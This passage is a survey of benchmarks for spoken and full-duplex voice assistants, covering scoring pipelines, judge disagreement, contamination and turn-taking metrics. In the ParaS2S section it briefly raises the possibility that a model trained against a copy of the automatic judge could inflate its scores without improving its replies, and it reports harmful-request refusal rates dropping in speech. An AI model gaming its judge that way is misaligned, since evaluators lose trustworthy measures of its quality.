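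| IFEval | 345 | follow instructions about the form of the answer | fixed rules |
| AdvBench | 520 | refuse harmful requests | search for refusal phrases |

CommonEval and SD-QA use human recordings. For the other sets, GPT-4o rewrote symbols that are hard to pronounce, Google's synthesiser read the text aloud, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

A cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1 overall, while the best open end-to-end model, DiVA, scored 55.7. Chen and colleagues also gave most systems the same requests as text. LLaMA-Omni, which uses the same Whisper encoder and language model as the cascade, scored 7 points below it on text. LLaMA-Omni's own score fell from 74.3 on text to 37.5 on speech, so most of its deficit came from processing spoken input.

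The safety results are harder to interpret because the grader only checks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". LLaMA-Omni refused 98 per cent of harmful requests in text and 11 per cent in speech, but the grader also counts a harmless answer to a misheard request as a failure to refuse.

Chen and colleagues used synthesised speech because recording people is expensive. They found that it ranks models in much the same order as recorded speech, but it can still hide a weakness. On CommonEval, VITA scored 3.21 out of 5 with synthesised questions and 2.15 with the original recordings, while no other model's score differed by more than 0.21.

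### One reply through the scoring chain

VoiceBench grades the text a model writes, because some of the models it tests can't speak. URO-Bench, which Yan and colleagues published in 2025, grades what the model says aloud, since a caller hears only the audio. URO stands for understanding, reasoning and oral conversation. According to *VISAGENT* (2026), which describes a voice assistant tested on URO-Bench, the suite has a basic and a "pro" track with 20 test sets each. The English sets listed in *From Text to Talk* (2025) include 582 maths problems, 190 multi-turn conversations and 43 requests to sing, recite poems or read tongue twisters.

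The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the main scoring steps, in which Whisper transcribes the spoken reply and GPT-4o mini grades the transcript. In *CoSTA*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also assess the audio using the word error rate between the transcript and the text the model wrote alongside its speech, and using UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural listeners would find the voice.

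Suppose the question is how many days it takes to read a 150-page book at ten pages a day, and the model works out the right answer, fifteen.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| A synthesiser reads the question | It mispronounces a number |
| The model listens and writes "fifteen days" | It mishears the question or miscalculates |
| The model speaks its answer | It slurs or skips a word |
| Whisper transcribes the speech | It writes "fifty days" |
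| GPT-4o mini grades the transcript | It rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one |
| UTMOS rates the voice | It gives a high rating to clearly spoken wrong words |

Let *a* be the share of replies that are right, *m* the share of right replies that the chain marks wrong, and *f* the share of wrong replies that it marks right. Then

reported score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Two models that each get 80 per cent of the answers right can score differently if one has a clearer voice. If f, the share of wrong answers marked right, is 10 per cent for both, and m, the share of right answers marked wrong, is 5 per cent for the clearer model and 15 per cent for the other, they score 78 and 70. Some of that penalty is fair, since a caller might also mishear the second model. But the words Whisper gets wrong won't always be the ones a human listener mishears.

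The word error rate measures how far a model's speech differs from its text, so it can reveal answers that were garbled when spoken. In Deng and colleagues' English tests, Kimi-Audio had a word error rate of 35 per cent and scored 0.6 per cent on the maths problems. Some of its answers may have been correct in its text but garbled in its speech. UTMOS predicts how natural the speech sounds. In Chinese, Step-Audio 2 mini had the best UTMOS score of four existing models (3.62) but also the highest word error rate (7.5 per cent).

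### Scores that depend on the scorer

For SD-QA's factual questions, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and PANDA, a program that decides whether an answer matches a reference. They report that both correlate strongly with human judgements. The two graders nevertheless disagree about which system is better:

| System | Correct according to PANDA | Correct according to GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
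| Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 61.1% | 89.9% |

The Llama cascade scores 11 points higher than GPT-4o Audio under PANDA but 21 points lower under GPT-4o mini. VoiceBench averages the two results. The choice of scorer has less effect on the overall score, which covers seven sets. Overall, GPT-4o Audio would lead the Llama cascade by 5.1 points under PANDA alone and by 9.7 under GPT-4o mini alone.

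The selection of questions also favours GPT-4o. To remove questions whose answers change, such as the population of Dallas, Chen and colleagues kept only those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o had answered correctly. This excluded any question that only Llama could answer.

Developers run URO-Bench themselves and publish conflicting scores. Tencent's report on its own speech model, the *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), gives results for MLC-zh, a set of reasoning questions in Chinese, as do Deng and colleagues.

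| Model | Deng and colleagues | Covo-Audio report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.5 | 61.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 80.9 | 52.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 78.2 | 74.9 |

The top two models in one column are the bottom two in the other. Tencent copied its figures for Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio from the Step-Audio 2 report and its GLM-4-Voice figure from Yan and colleagues, so one column combines figures from three research groups. Differences in prompts, generation settings or judge versions could explain the conflict. Nekvinda and Dušek addressed the same problem in MultiWOZ by collecting the systems' outputs and scoring them all with one program. URO-Bench needs the same approach, using audio files instead of text.

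### What a transcript loses

A transcript of "I just bumped into my ex" doesn't show whether the speaker is pleased or miserable. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a test around such sentences. They synthesised 1,200 prompts, each in two contrasting styles, covering emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and added 1,490 recordings from two collections of emotional dialogue. A language model wrote the prompts and discarded any whose words revealed the style or whose correct reply didn't depend on it. For example, an adult who says "I need instructions on buying stock with my money" should get the instructions, while a child should be told that a parent has to open the account.

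The table shows scores out of 5 from an automatic judge and from ten people outside the project, who rated a sample. GPT-4o's automatic score is for its API, and its human score is for ChatGPT's voice mode.

| System | Automatic judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| cascade that ignores tone | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| GPT-4o | 3.40 | 3.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Kimi-Audio, trained by Yang and colleagues | 4.38 | 4.30 |
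| cascade given the true words and style | 4.73 | 4.92 |

A cascade that cannot detect tone scores almost as well as GPT-4o. Scores near 3 are common because a model often gives the same reply to both versions of a sentence, which scores 5 for one and 1 for the other. The trained version of Kimi-Audio learned from a copy of the automatic judge, so it could have learned to raise its scores without giving better replies, but the human ratings make that unlikely.

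Yang and colleagues also tested the judges against three expert raters. An audio model that listened to both speakers and gave a score had an average correlation of 0.62 with the experts. It often guessed the tone from the words. In their own judge, separate programs transcribe the speech, label the caller's style and describe the tone of the reply, and then GPT-4.1 grades the resulting text. This judge's correlation was 0.72, or 0.78 when it received the caller's true style.

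However, the correlation was already 0.76 when the judge was given the caller's true style but no description of the reply's tone. Adding that description raised it by only 0.02. The judge is therefore good at deciding whether the words of a reply suit the caller's mood, but there is much less evidence that it can grade the voice a model speaks them in.

The ten outside raters gave higher scores than the experts, and Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may tolerate a reply that ignores their tone of voice. The paper's scoring guide also raises a question of values, because it gives the lowest mark for recommending men's products to a woman and so rewards a model for guessing what callers want from the pitch of their voices.

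*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of skills with 17,577 items. In the first part, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gives a reply 1 point if it is wrong, 3 if it is right but stiff, and 5 if it is right and sounds like conversation. In the second part, models must identify features such as accent, emotion and background music, or produce them on request.

| Model | Hard questions | Everyday questions | Identifying features | Producing features |
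|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 58.2 | 68.8 | 48.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 39.5 | 55.8 | 49.6 | 62.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 32.0 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.8 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 41.1 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 30.4 | 48.5 | 57.4 | 55.7 |

GPT-4o Audio's lead on hard questions is smaller than the reported averages suggest. Its average of 58.2 is the plain mean of its seven category scores, but the other models' reported averages differ from the means of their category scores. Qwen3-Omni's plain mean is 44.8, which reduces the gap from 18.7 points to 13.4.

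Some models scored worse than guessing at identifying features of the speaker. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified whether a speaker was male or female 21 per cent of the time and MiMo-Audio 20 per cent, whereas guessing would give about 50 per cent. GPT-4o Audio chose the right age group from four options 20 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give about 25 per cent. These models may have declined to answer or used words that the scorer didn't recognise.

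WavBench also includes conversations in which the model has to pick up the caller's mood without being told to. Over several turns, all five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 10 for tone of voice, too close to the minimum to rank them. Li and colleagues give no figures for how well Gemini's scores agree with human ratings. This is a serious gap because the audio judge in ParaS2S often based its scores on the words rather than the voice.

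### Ambiguity, omission and reference

Emphasis can change what a sentence means. "A green house" is a glass building if the speaker stresses "green" and a house painted green if the speaker stresses "house". *C³* (Ma, Tao and Guo, 2025) contains 1,079 items in English and Chinese in which a model must resolve such an ambiguity, supply words the speaker leaves out, or identify what a pronoun refers to. Of the ten end-to-end models tested, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview scored highest in English, with 55.7 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored highest in Chinese, with 40.1 per cent.

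Detecting missing words was much easier than supplying them. In Chinese, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview recognised 83 per cent of omissions but supplied the missing words in only 6 per cent of cases.

Ma and colleagues left out cascades because a transcript loses pauses, intonation and stress. But only 66 of the items test ambiguity of sound, while 600 concern pronouns, which a transcript preserves. Including a cascade would have shown how much of the benchmark depends on information that a transcript loses. The test of longer conversations is also narrow, since the model only receives the caller's first question again, with an instruction to give the same answer as before. Qwen2.5-Omni did this 96 per cent of the time in English and GPT-4o-Audio-Preview 47 per cent, but these scores may reflect memory and obedience more than conversational ability.

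Ma and colleagues average the scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 so that neither model's bias decides the result. Each model's scores had a correlation above 0.87 with those of three human experts. However, the experts graded only GPT-4o-Audio-Preview's replies, so the figure may not hold for weaker models with less fluent answers. People graded all the audio for the items that ask a model to speak with a particular pause or intonation.

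### Questions the models may have seen

VoiceBench, URO-Bench and WavBench all include material from AlpacaEval and OpenBookQA, which anyone can download. A model that saw these questions in training could score higher on all three suites. Chen and colleagues chose a synthesiser that none of their models had trained on, but the models could still have seen the questions themselves.

Comparing a model's text and speech scores removes part of the effect of memorisation, because a memorised answer helps with both. Some of the effect remains, because a model that recognises only a few words of a famous question may still recall the answer and so appear to understand speech better than it does.

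Li and colleagues rewrote their source questions as spoken scenes, such as a chat in a coffee shop, which makes word-for-word recall less likely, though the answers stay the same. C³ takes some of its material from Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles behind GLUE's WNLI task, so memorisation may partly explain GPT-4o-Audio-Preview's 91 per cent on English pronouns. ParaS2S has new prompts, but the improved Kimi-Audio was trained on thousands of others made by the same procedure. Organisers could measure the problem by writing new questions of equal difficulty and seeing how far each model's score falls.

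### Coverage and recent scores

The table adds VocalBench, a 2025 suite described in *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025).

| Suite | Size | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | 5,783 requests | same requests as text and speech | ignores the spoken reply |
| URO-Bench | 40 test sets | grades speech in two languages | conflicting published scores |
| VocalBench | about 9,400 items | content, voice quality and noise | limited to 16 basic skills |
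| ParaS2S | 3,890 utterances | same words in contrasting styles | weak evidence on the reply's tone |
| WavBench | 17,577 items | ten features of voice and sound | no reported check against people |
| C³ | 1,079 items | ambiguity and missing words | no cascade for comparison |

The newest URO-Bench results come from developers testing their own systems. *VISAGENT*, from October 2026, reports an average of 71.5 on nine basic Chinese test sets, 0.6 points above the best rival, and 66.5 on seven harder ones, 6.4 points above the best rival. Covo-Audio scored 85.7 on the English maths problems, compared with 80.0 for GPT-4o Audio. None of these results covers the frontier models of late 2026, so they don't show how much room for improvement remains.

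Some low scores also seem to reflect a poor fit between model and test. In Tencent's results, MiMo-Audio scored 0.4 per cent on repeating Chinese sentences but had the highest score on a Chinese listening exam, 92.7. It probably replied to the sentences instead of repeating them. Qwen3-Omni scored 9.5 on the English maths problems, although its predecessor had scored 63.5. Evaluators should listen to replies like these before averaging the scores to rank models.

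All these suites start scoring the reply after the caller's recording ends. A model is not penalized for pausing for four seconds, and it never has to handle an interruption.

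## Full-Duplex-Bench and its successors: scoring turn-taking

In conversation, people hardly wait for each other. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of talk between pairs of voice actors for *TURNBENCH*. In smooth handovers, the new speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the other had finished. A voice assistant seems slow if it waits two seconds to be sure the caller is done, but it is worse if it starts talking whenever the caller hesitates.

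A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it has to decide from moment to moment whether to talk. The short invented call below shows these decisions.

| Seconds | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.3 | caller | "I need a room for Friday" |
| 2.0–3.1 | caller | "somewhere near the station" |
| 3.3–7.3 | system | "There's a double room at ninety pounds, and breakfast is" |
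| 4.8–5.1 | caller | "mm-hm" |
| 7.0–8.2 | caller | "sorry, I meant Saturday" |
| 8.9 | system | "Let me check Saturday" |

The silence after "Friday" is a pause, because the caller goes on. The turn ends at 3.1 seconds. The "mm-hm" is a backchannel, so the system rightly keeps talking, while "sorry, I meant Saturday" is an interruption, so the system has to stop talking. Both produce overlap, with the caller and the system speaking at once. The system's stop latency, from the start of the interruption until it falls silent, is 0.3 seconds. Its response latency, from the end of the interruption to its next words, is 0.7 seconds.

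The silence a fifth of a second after "Friday" is the same as the silence a fifth of a second after "station", so the system has to use the words and intonation to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

### Four situations and one rate

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) built *Full-Duplex-Bench* from 727 clips, which they play to a system while recording its output. Their main metric is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the system takes the floor. Speech that lasts less than a second and has fewer than two words counts as a backchannel, and any other speech counts as a takeover.

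| Situation | Clips | What the system hears | Good takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause | 216 recorded, 137 synthesised | a speaker who hesitates and goes on | low |
| backchannel | 55 recorded | a speaker who talks at length | low |
| turn end | 119 recorded | a speaker who finishes | high |
| interruption | 200 synthesised | a user who cuts in with a new request | high |

The rule is easy to apply but crude. It classifies a murmured "oh really" as a takeover, but not a quick "Yes" that answers a question.

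The next table gives takeover rates in per cent. The pause rates use only recorded clips. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) collected the figures in *An LLM Is All You Need*, and their own system is in the last row. The fourth column is the turn-end rate minus the pause rate.

| System | Pauses | Turn ends | Difference | Backchannel clips | Interruptions | Latency at turn ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
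| Moshi | 98.0 | 94.1 | −3.9 | 100 | 100 | 0.27 s |
| dGSLM | 93.5 | 97.5 | 4.0 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 0.35 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1 | 33.6 | −14.5 | 63.6 | 86.7 | 0.95 s |
| PersonaPlex | 66.2 | 99.2 | 33.0 | 32.7 | 100 | 0.07 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 31.0 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 9.1 | 89.1 | 1.30 s |
| GPT-Realtime | 12.0 | 100 | 88.0 | 0 | 97.0 | 1.47 s |
| Chen and colleagues | 26.7 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 14.5 | 99.8 | 0.44 s |

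Moshi, an early end-to-end model, looks excellent at turn ends and interruptions, but it talks in nearly every clip whatever the speaker is doing, so the difference column is more informative. GPT-Realtime separates pauses from turn ends best but takes about a second and a half to reply. PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi with further training, replies almost immediately but also starts talking during two thirds of the pauses.

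PersonaPlex's latency of 0.07 seconds may make it look better than it is. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) notes that the official metric sets latency to zero when a system starts speaking before the user's turn ends.

Research groups also run and report the benchmark differently. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), the tested model receives the instruction "You enjoy having a good conversation" in three of the situations and plays a friendly teacher in the fourth. Chen and colleagues instead used the long persona prompt from their system's training. *D2* (2026) reports pause handling as 100 minus the takeover rate, using only the synthesised clips. By this measure, Freeze-Omni scores 35.8 on those clips but would score 51.9 on the recorded ones.

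### Comparing backchannels with human timing

To learn when people say "mm-hm", Lin and colleagues used a collection in which 118 volunteers listened to recordings and responded wherever it felt natural. About 59 people responded to each clip. Lin and colleagues divide the clip into windows of 200 milliseconds and calculate the share Q(i) of human backchannels in each window i. The system's own backchannels give a second distribution, P(i). The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are:

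JSD = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i)), where M(i) = (P(i) + Q(i)) / 2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the human responses fall evenly in two windows and the system says "mm-hm" once, in one of them. Then P is (1, 0), Q is (0.5, 0.5), M is (0.75, 0.25), and the divergence is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31.

Silence can score better than a well-timed backchannel because Q pools responses from dozens of people, while P comes from a single listener. If the human responses are spread evenly over 20 windows, one perfectly timed "mm-hm" has a divergence of 0.86. Lin and colleagues treat a silent system as if its backchannels were spread over the whole clip. In a 30-second clip, silence would then have a lower, and therefore better, divergence of 0.70.

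The published scores range from 0.65 for PersonaPlex to 0.997 for Freeze-Omni. Freeze-Omni was almost silent when it didn't take over, so its score seems inconsistent with the stated rule, and the scoring code may treat silence differently. Either way, the metric is better suited to systems that backchannel often.

### What 55 clips can show

A takeover rate is a proportion *p* measured on *n* clips, and its 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

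margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 55 backchannel clips is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 55) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points either way. On the 200 interruption clips, it is 7 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,070 clips.

On the backchannel clips, dGSLM took over in 38 and Freeze-Omni in 35, a difference too small to rank the two. The gap between PersonaPlex's 18 and Gemini's 5 is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Since every system hears the same clips, researchers could compare systems more precisely by publishing the result for each clip. Chen and colleagues warn that differences of a few points on these sets are within the variation between runs.

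### Overlap: when to stop and when to carry on

The first version mostly tests what a system does during the user's turn. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) play one of about 500 synthesised utterances while the system is speaking. The user may interrupt, backchannel or speak to someone else, or a stranger may talk in the background. In the last two cases, the researchers lower the volume and muffle the sound so that the speech seems to come from further away.

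GPT-4o reads a transcript of what the system says next and classifies it as responding to the overlapping speech, resuming what it was saying, expressing confusion, or doing something irrelevant, which includes staying silent. After an interruption, the system should stop quickly and respond. In the other three kinds of overlap, it should keep talking, so a long stop latency is good. A short response latency is good in all four.

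The table shows how often each system did the right thing, in per cent.

| System | Responds to an interruption | Resumes after a backchannel | Resumes when the user addresses others | Resumes after background speech | Stop latency, interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 70 | 2 | 4 | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 50 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 1.16 s |
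| Gemini Live | 33 | 93 | 99 | 30 | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 2.25 s |

Lin and colleagues see two strategies. GPT-4o Realtime stops talking in response to almost anything, including a caller's remark to a grandmother in the room, while Nova Sonic keeps talking even through most real interruptions.

The benchmark reports no overall average, and one would be misleading. Three of the four situations reward a system for continuing to talk, so a system that ignored the user would score 0 on interruptions and 100 on the other three, for a mean of 75. Only Nova Sonic, with a mean of 77.5, would beat it. A suite that includes these tests should report interruptions separately.

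### The same sound under three definitions

Benchmarks differ on what counts as a backchannel. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) automatically labels any utterance of 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel, so it would reward a system for talking through a caller's 0.4-second "Stop!". Annotators for TurnBench would label the same "Stop!" an interruption, because they judge whether the listener claims the floor, regardless of length. They would also label a long, delighted reaction a backchannel, while the first Full-Duplex-Bench would count it as a takeover.

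Jiang and colleagues took their categories from conversation analysis, the branch of linguistics that studies how people organise talk. Three annotators labelled each stretch of speech, and a label counted only if at least two agreed on it and on its timing. Agreement was high (chance-corrected κ of 0.78). The corpus contains 1,151 interruptions that met this standard and covers six types of conversation, from storytelling to argument.

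Each of the 14 systems tested outputs a list of times when it detected the end of a turn or the start of an interruption. A time counts as correct if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the true event and 3 seconds after it. The table shows seven of the systems. "False alarms" are pauses mistaken for turn ends, or backchannels and noises mistaken for interruptions.

| System | Turn ends found | False alarms | Median delay | Interruptions found | False alarms | Median delay |
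|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −0.12 s | 99.6% | 44.5% | 0.12 s |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s | 99.0% | 45.8% | 0.18 s |
| OpenAI Realtime, uses meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s | 48.4% | 27.1% | 0.20 s |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1.02 s | 10.7% | 9.3% | 0.16 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s | 94.5% | 10.7% | 0.99 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s | – | – | – |
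| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s | – | – | – |

VAP, which predicts which speaker will be talking in the next moments, has the best balance. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned some of the detectors on their own training data but ran the commercial ones unchanged, so the methods in the table weren't tested on equal terms.

An interruption and a backchannel sound alike when they begin. Detectors that decide within a fifth of a second either mistake many backchannels for interruptions or miss many interruptions, and VAP does well because it waits about a second. GPT-4o Realtime stopped after roughly 0.2 seconds in all four overlap situations, so it was probably reacting to the sound of a voice before there was enough speech to tell the situations apart. A short stop latency after interruptions is impressive only if the same system keeps talking through backchannels.

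Every system that Jiang and colleagues scored on interruptions raised more false alarms in casual talk, which is full of backchannels, than in arguments, so a benchmark built only from debates would make interruption detectors look better than they are.

Moshi's scores vary widely between benchmarks. It took the floor at 94 per cent of turn ends in Full-Duplex-Bench, but detected only 23 per cent of turn ends in TurnBench, where sessions last about twelve minutes and it gradually fell silent. Its takeover rate at pauses was 98 per cent in Full-Duplex-Bench and 25.5 per cent in M3-DuplexBench, although both use the same collection of video calls. M3-DuplexBench counts only speech that starts during the pause or just before it, while Full-Duplex-Bench can also count speech that began earlier.

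The conversation before the clip also affects the score. When Fukuda and colleagues gave Moshi a single turn without the preceding conversation, its takeover rate was only 2.5 points higher at turn ends than at pauses. When they first forced both sides of the original conversation into its memory, the difference was 54 points. Short isolated clips can therefore make a system look unable to tell a pause from a turn end when it mainly lacks context.

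M3-DuplexBench also covers Japanese, with about an hour of test dialogue each for casual chat and spoken questions. Two Japanese versions of Moshi separated pauses from turn ends poorly. LLM-jp-Moshi took over at 84 per cent of turn ends and 69 per cent of pauses, and J-Moshi at 32 and 23 per cent, compared with 73 and 25.5 per cent for the English Moshi. The difference may have more to do with the Japanese models' training data than with Japanese itself, but two models are too few to tell.

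### When silence is the right answer

All these tests specify in advance what the system should do in each situation. *Talking Turns* (2025) instead learns the norm from people. It trains a model to predict turn-taking events in conversations between humans and uses that model to judge dialogue systems. In its user study, systems sometimes failed to speak up, interrupted too aggressively and rarely backchannelled. Lin and colleagues object that a judge trained on one collection of conversations may not suit other kinds.

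Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) go further in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, arguing that the right moment to speak depends on what the other speaker intends. "What was I thinking?" followed by silence may need no reply, while "What time does it leave?" needs one immediately. Their benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 episodes for which annotators chose among six intents. The speaker may want an immediate answer, want a considered one, ask rhetorically, be holding the floor, invite a backchannel or other cooperative overlap, or have given up on the sentence.

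For each intent, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate from human conversations how likely a reply is at each moment. They put the chance of no reply at 5 per cent when the speaker wants an immediate answer and 85 per cent for a rhetorical question. In essence, the timing score for an episode is

score = 1 − Σ w(t) × (H(t) − R(t))² / Σ w(t)

where *t* runs from 2 seconds before the end of the turn to 5 seconds after it. H(t) is the share of people who would have replied by time *t*. R(t) is 0 until the system speaks and 1 from then on. The weight w(t) is largest at the times when people usually reply. If annotators disagree about the intent, H(t) mixes the curves for the intents they chose.

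After a rhetorical question, H(t) never rises above 0.15. Before weighting, a silent system therefore loses at most 0.15², or about 0.02, at any moment, while a system that replies at once loses at least 0.85², or about 0.72, at every moment from then on. If the speaker wanted an immediate answer, H(t) rises towards 0.95 and silence loses more than replying. The complete score also covers reply length and disruptive overlap.

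| System | TACT score | Rank on TACT | Rank under fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.86 | – | – |
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0.47 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 0.46 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.44 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.38 | 5 | 5 |
| cascade with VAP as its turn detector | 0.35 | – | – |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.33 | 8 | 9 |
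| Moshi | 0.30 | 10 | 2 |
| a system that never replies | 0.18 | – | – |

The top two systems are too close to rank, but both score far below people. The systems answer almost everything quickly. People replied within a second to only 7 per cent of rhetorical questions and 12 per cent of turns that called for thought, whereas Moshi did so for at least 95 per cent of each. People began 63 per cent of invited backchannels while the speaker was still talking, compared with 14 per cent for PersonaPlex and less than 6 per cent for every other system.

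Shamsaie and Modarressi asked five people to rate the systems' behaviour on 1,280 further episodes. TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with these ratings, compared with 0.46 for a combination of fixed pass-or-fail rules modelled on Full-Duplex-Bench. Fixed rules that took the intent into account reached 0.62, so both considering the intent and scoring gradually seem to help.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Full-Duplex-Bench, which has no official overall score. Shamsaie and Modarressi had to construct one, and it ranked Moshi second because Moshi replies fast, although the original results show that Moshi interrupts 98 per cent of pauses. Moshi and the high-thinking Gemini also account for 89 per cent of the squared rank differences between the two lists. Some agreement between TACT and the raters is also built in, because the human curves use annotators' opinions on when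 silence is acceptable, which the raters probably share.

Human timing may also be the wrong target for some products. A tutor should break in when a student makes a mistake, and a counsellor should mostly listen. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 912 cases to test whether systems follow instructions about how to behave. Gemini did best, following 64.4 per cent of the instructions. No system interrupted as instructed more than 12 per cent of the time.

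Tang and colleagues also ran the same cases without the instruction, a check that other benchmarks could copy. Fun-Audio-Chat stayed silent in 91 per cent of cases when told to, but it did slightly better without being told, so the instruction was not the reason for its silence. Gemini did respond to the instruction, which raised its backchannelling by 42.5 points.

### Which systems can take these tests

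Full-Duplex-Bench accepts any system that takes in live audio and returns audio, including cascades and closed commercial services. The other benchmarks are more restrictive. TurnBench scores full-duplex models only on turn ends, because a model may not be talking when the recorded interruption arrives. The delays it measures for these models also include the time needed to compose a reply, which a detector such as VAP doesn't have to do. In M3-DuplexBench, only the six models related to Moshi could be tested with the original conversation in memory, so no cascade has a score on that test. Tang and colleagues left out GPT-Realtime because, they say, its interface requires the user's side to signal an interruption.

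Cascades can do well or badly depending on their turn detector. DuplexCascade interrupted 0.3 per cent of the pauses in M3-DuplexBench, the best result, but took almost five seconds to reply at turn ends. The cascade with VAP did as well on TACT as some end-to-end models, but had the lowest backchannelling score of any system that spoke. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* that a system with a separate turn-taking module needs about half a second to respond even if the module decides in a tenth of a second, because the language model and synthesiser still have to run.

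Papers don't apply the architecture labels consistently. Lin and colleagues call Freeze-Omni a cascade, while Lu and colleagues put it among designs in which a separate module reads the language model's internal state. None of these benchmarks compares a cascade with an end-to-end model on a matched backbone, so they can't show which architecture takes turns better. The closest to a controlled test is TurnBench's pair of OpenAI settings, which differ only in how they detect turns. Switching from one to the other cut false alarms at pauses from 52.5 to 1.8 per cent, but also cut the share of turn ends detected from 95.5 to 30.3 per cent. A score for "GPT-Realtime" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states the setting.

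Lu and colleagues also describe a "realization gap" between what an architecture could do and what systems have been observed to do, because training data and tests both contain only some kinds of interaction. Mini-Omni2, for example, stops when the user says "Stop Omni" but doesn't otherwise react to speech while it talks. A test built around that phrase would make it look fully interruptible. Conversely, a system that fails on backchannels may have a suitable architecture but the wrong training data.

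Recorded callers can't adapt to a system's replies, which was also a problem in the tracking challenges. In M3-DuplexBench, a follow-up question may not fit the model's previous answer. PersonaPlex scored 25.5 out of 100 for correct answers with its own replies in memory and 33.0 with the original ones. To avoid this problem, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) uses an automated examiner that talks with the system over several turns. A third version tests whether systems can use tools when people hesitate and correct themselves.

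## τ-Voice and EVA-Bench: scoring whole tasks in live conversation

A system with perfect turn-taking may still fail to book a hotel. In 2026, several groups therefore tested whole tasks, using simulated callers that react to what the system says. Each caller has a task, and the system has tools that change a database. When the call ends, the evaluators check whether the database is in the right state. The same test works for cascades and end-to-end models because a system needs only an audio connection and the tools.

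### A call about a jigsaw puzzle

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for text agents, into telephone calls. The customer calls a shop in 114 of the tasks, an airline in 50 and a telecoms company in 114. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

GPT-4.1 receives the customer's instructions and writes the customer's lines, including hesitations, with "@" written as "at". A speech synthesiser reads the lines aloud in one of seven voices with different accents. The simulator then adds street noise and sudden sounds such as a barking dog, occasionally muffles the voice, compresses it to telephone quality and drops about 2 per cent of the audio.

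A program called the orchestrator passes audio between the caller and the system in ticks of 200 milliseconds. Both send audio in every tick, so they can talk at the same time. The commercial systems tested measure time by the audio they receive rather than by the clock, so the orchestrator can pause between ticks while GPT-4.1 writes the caller's next line. The caller normally waits for a second of silence before replying. While the system is talking, language models decide every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm".

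Google's Gemini Live took the jigsaw call, which lasted about three minutes. The table lists some of the events that Ray and colleagues logged.

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Gemini says "Hello!" while the caller is still explaining the problem | interrupts the caller |
| 68 s | the caller cuts in with "Jigsaw first"; Gemini stops, then says nothing for five seconds | fails to respond |
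| 82 s | the caller says "Give me a moment" to someone else; Gemini replies "Sure, take your time" | responds when it should not |
| 113 s | the caller cuts in with "Yeah, that's it"; Gemini keeps talking | fails to yield |
| 121 s | the caller says "mm-hmm"; Gemini keeps talking | correct |

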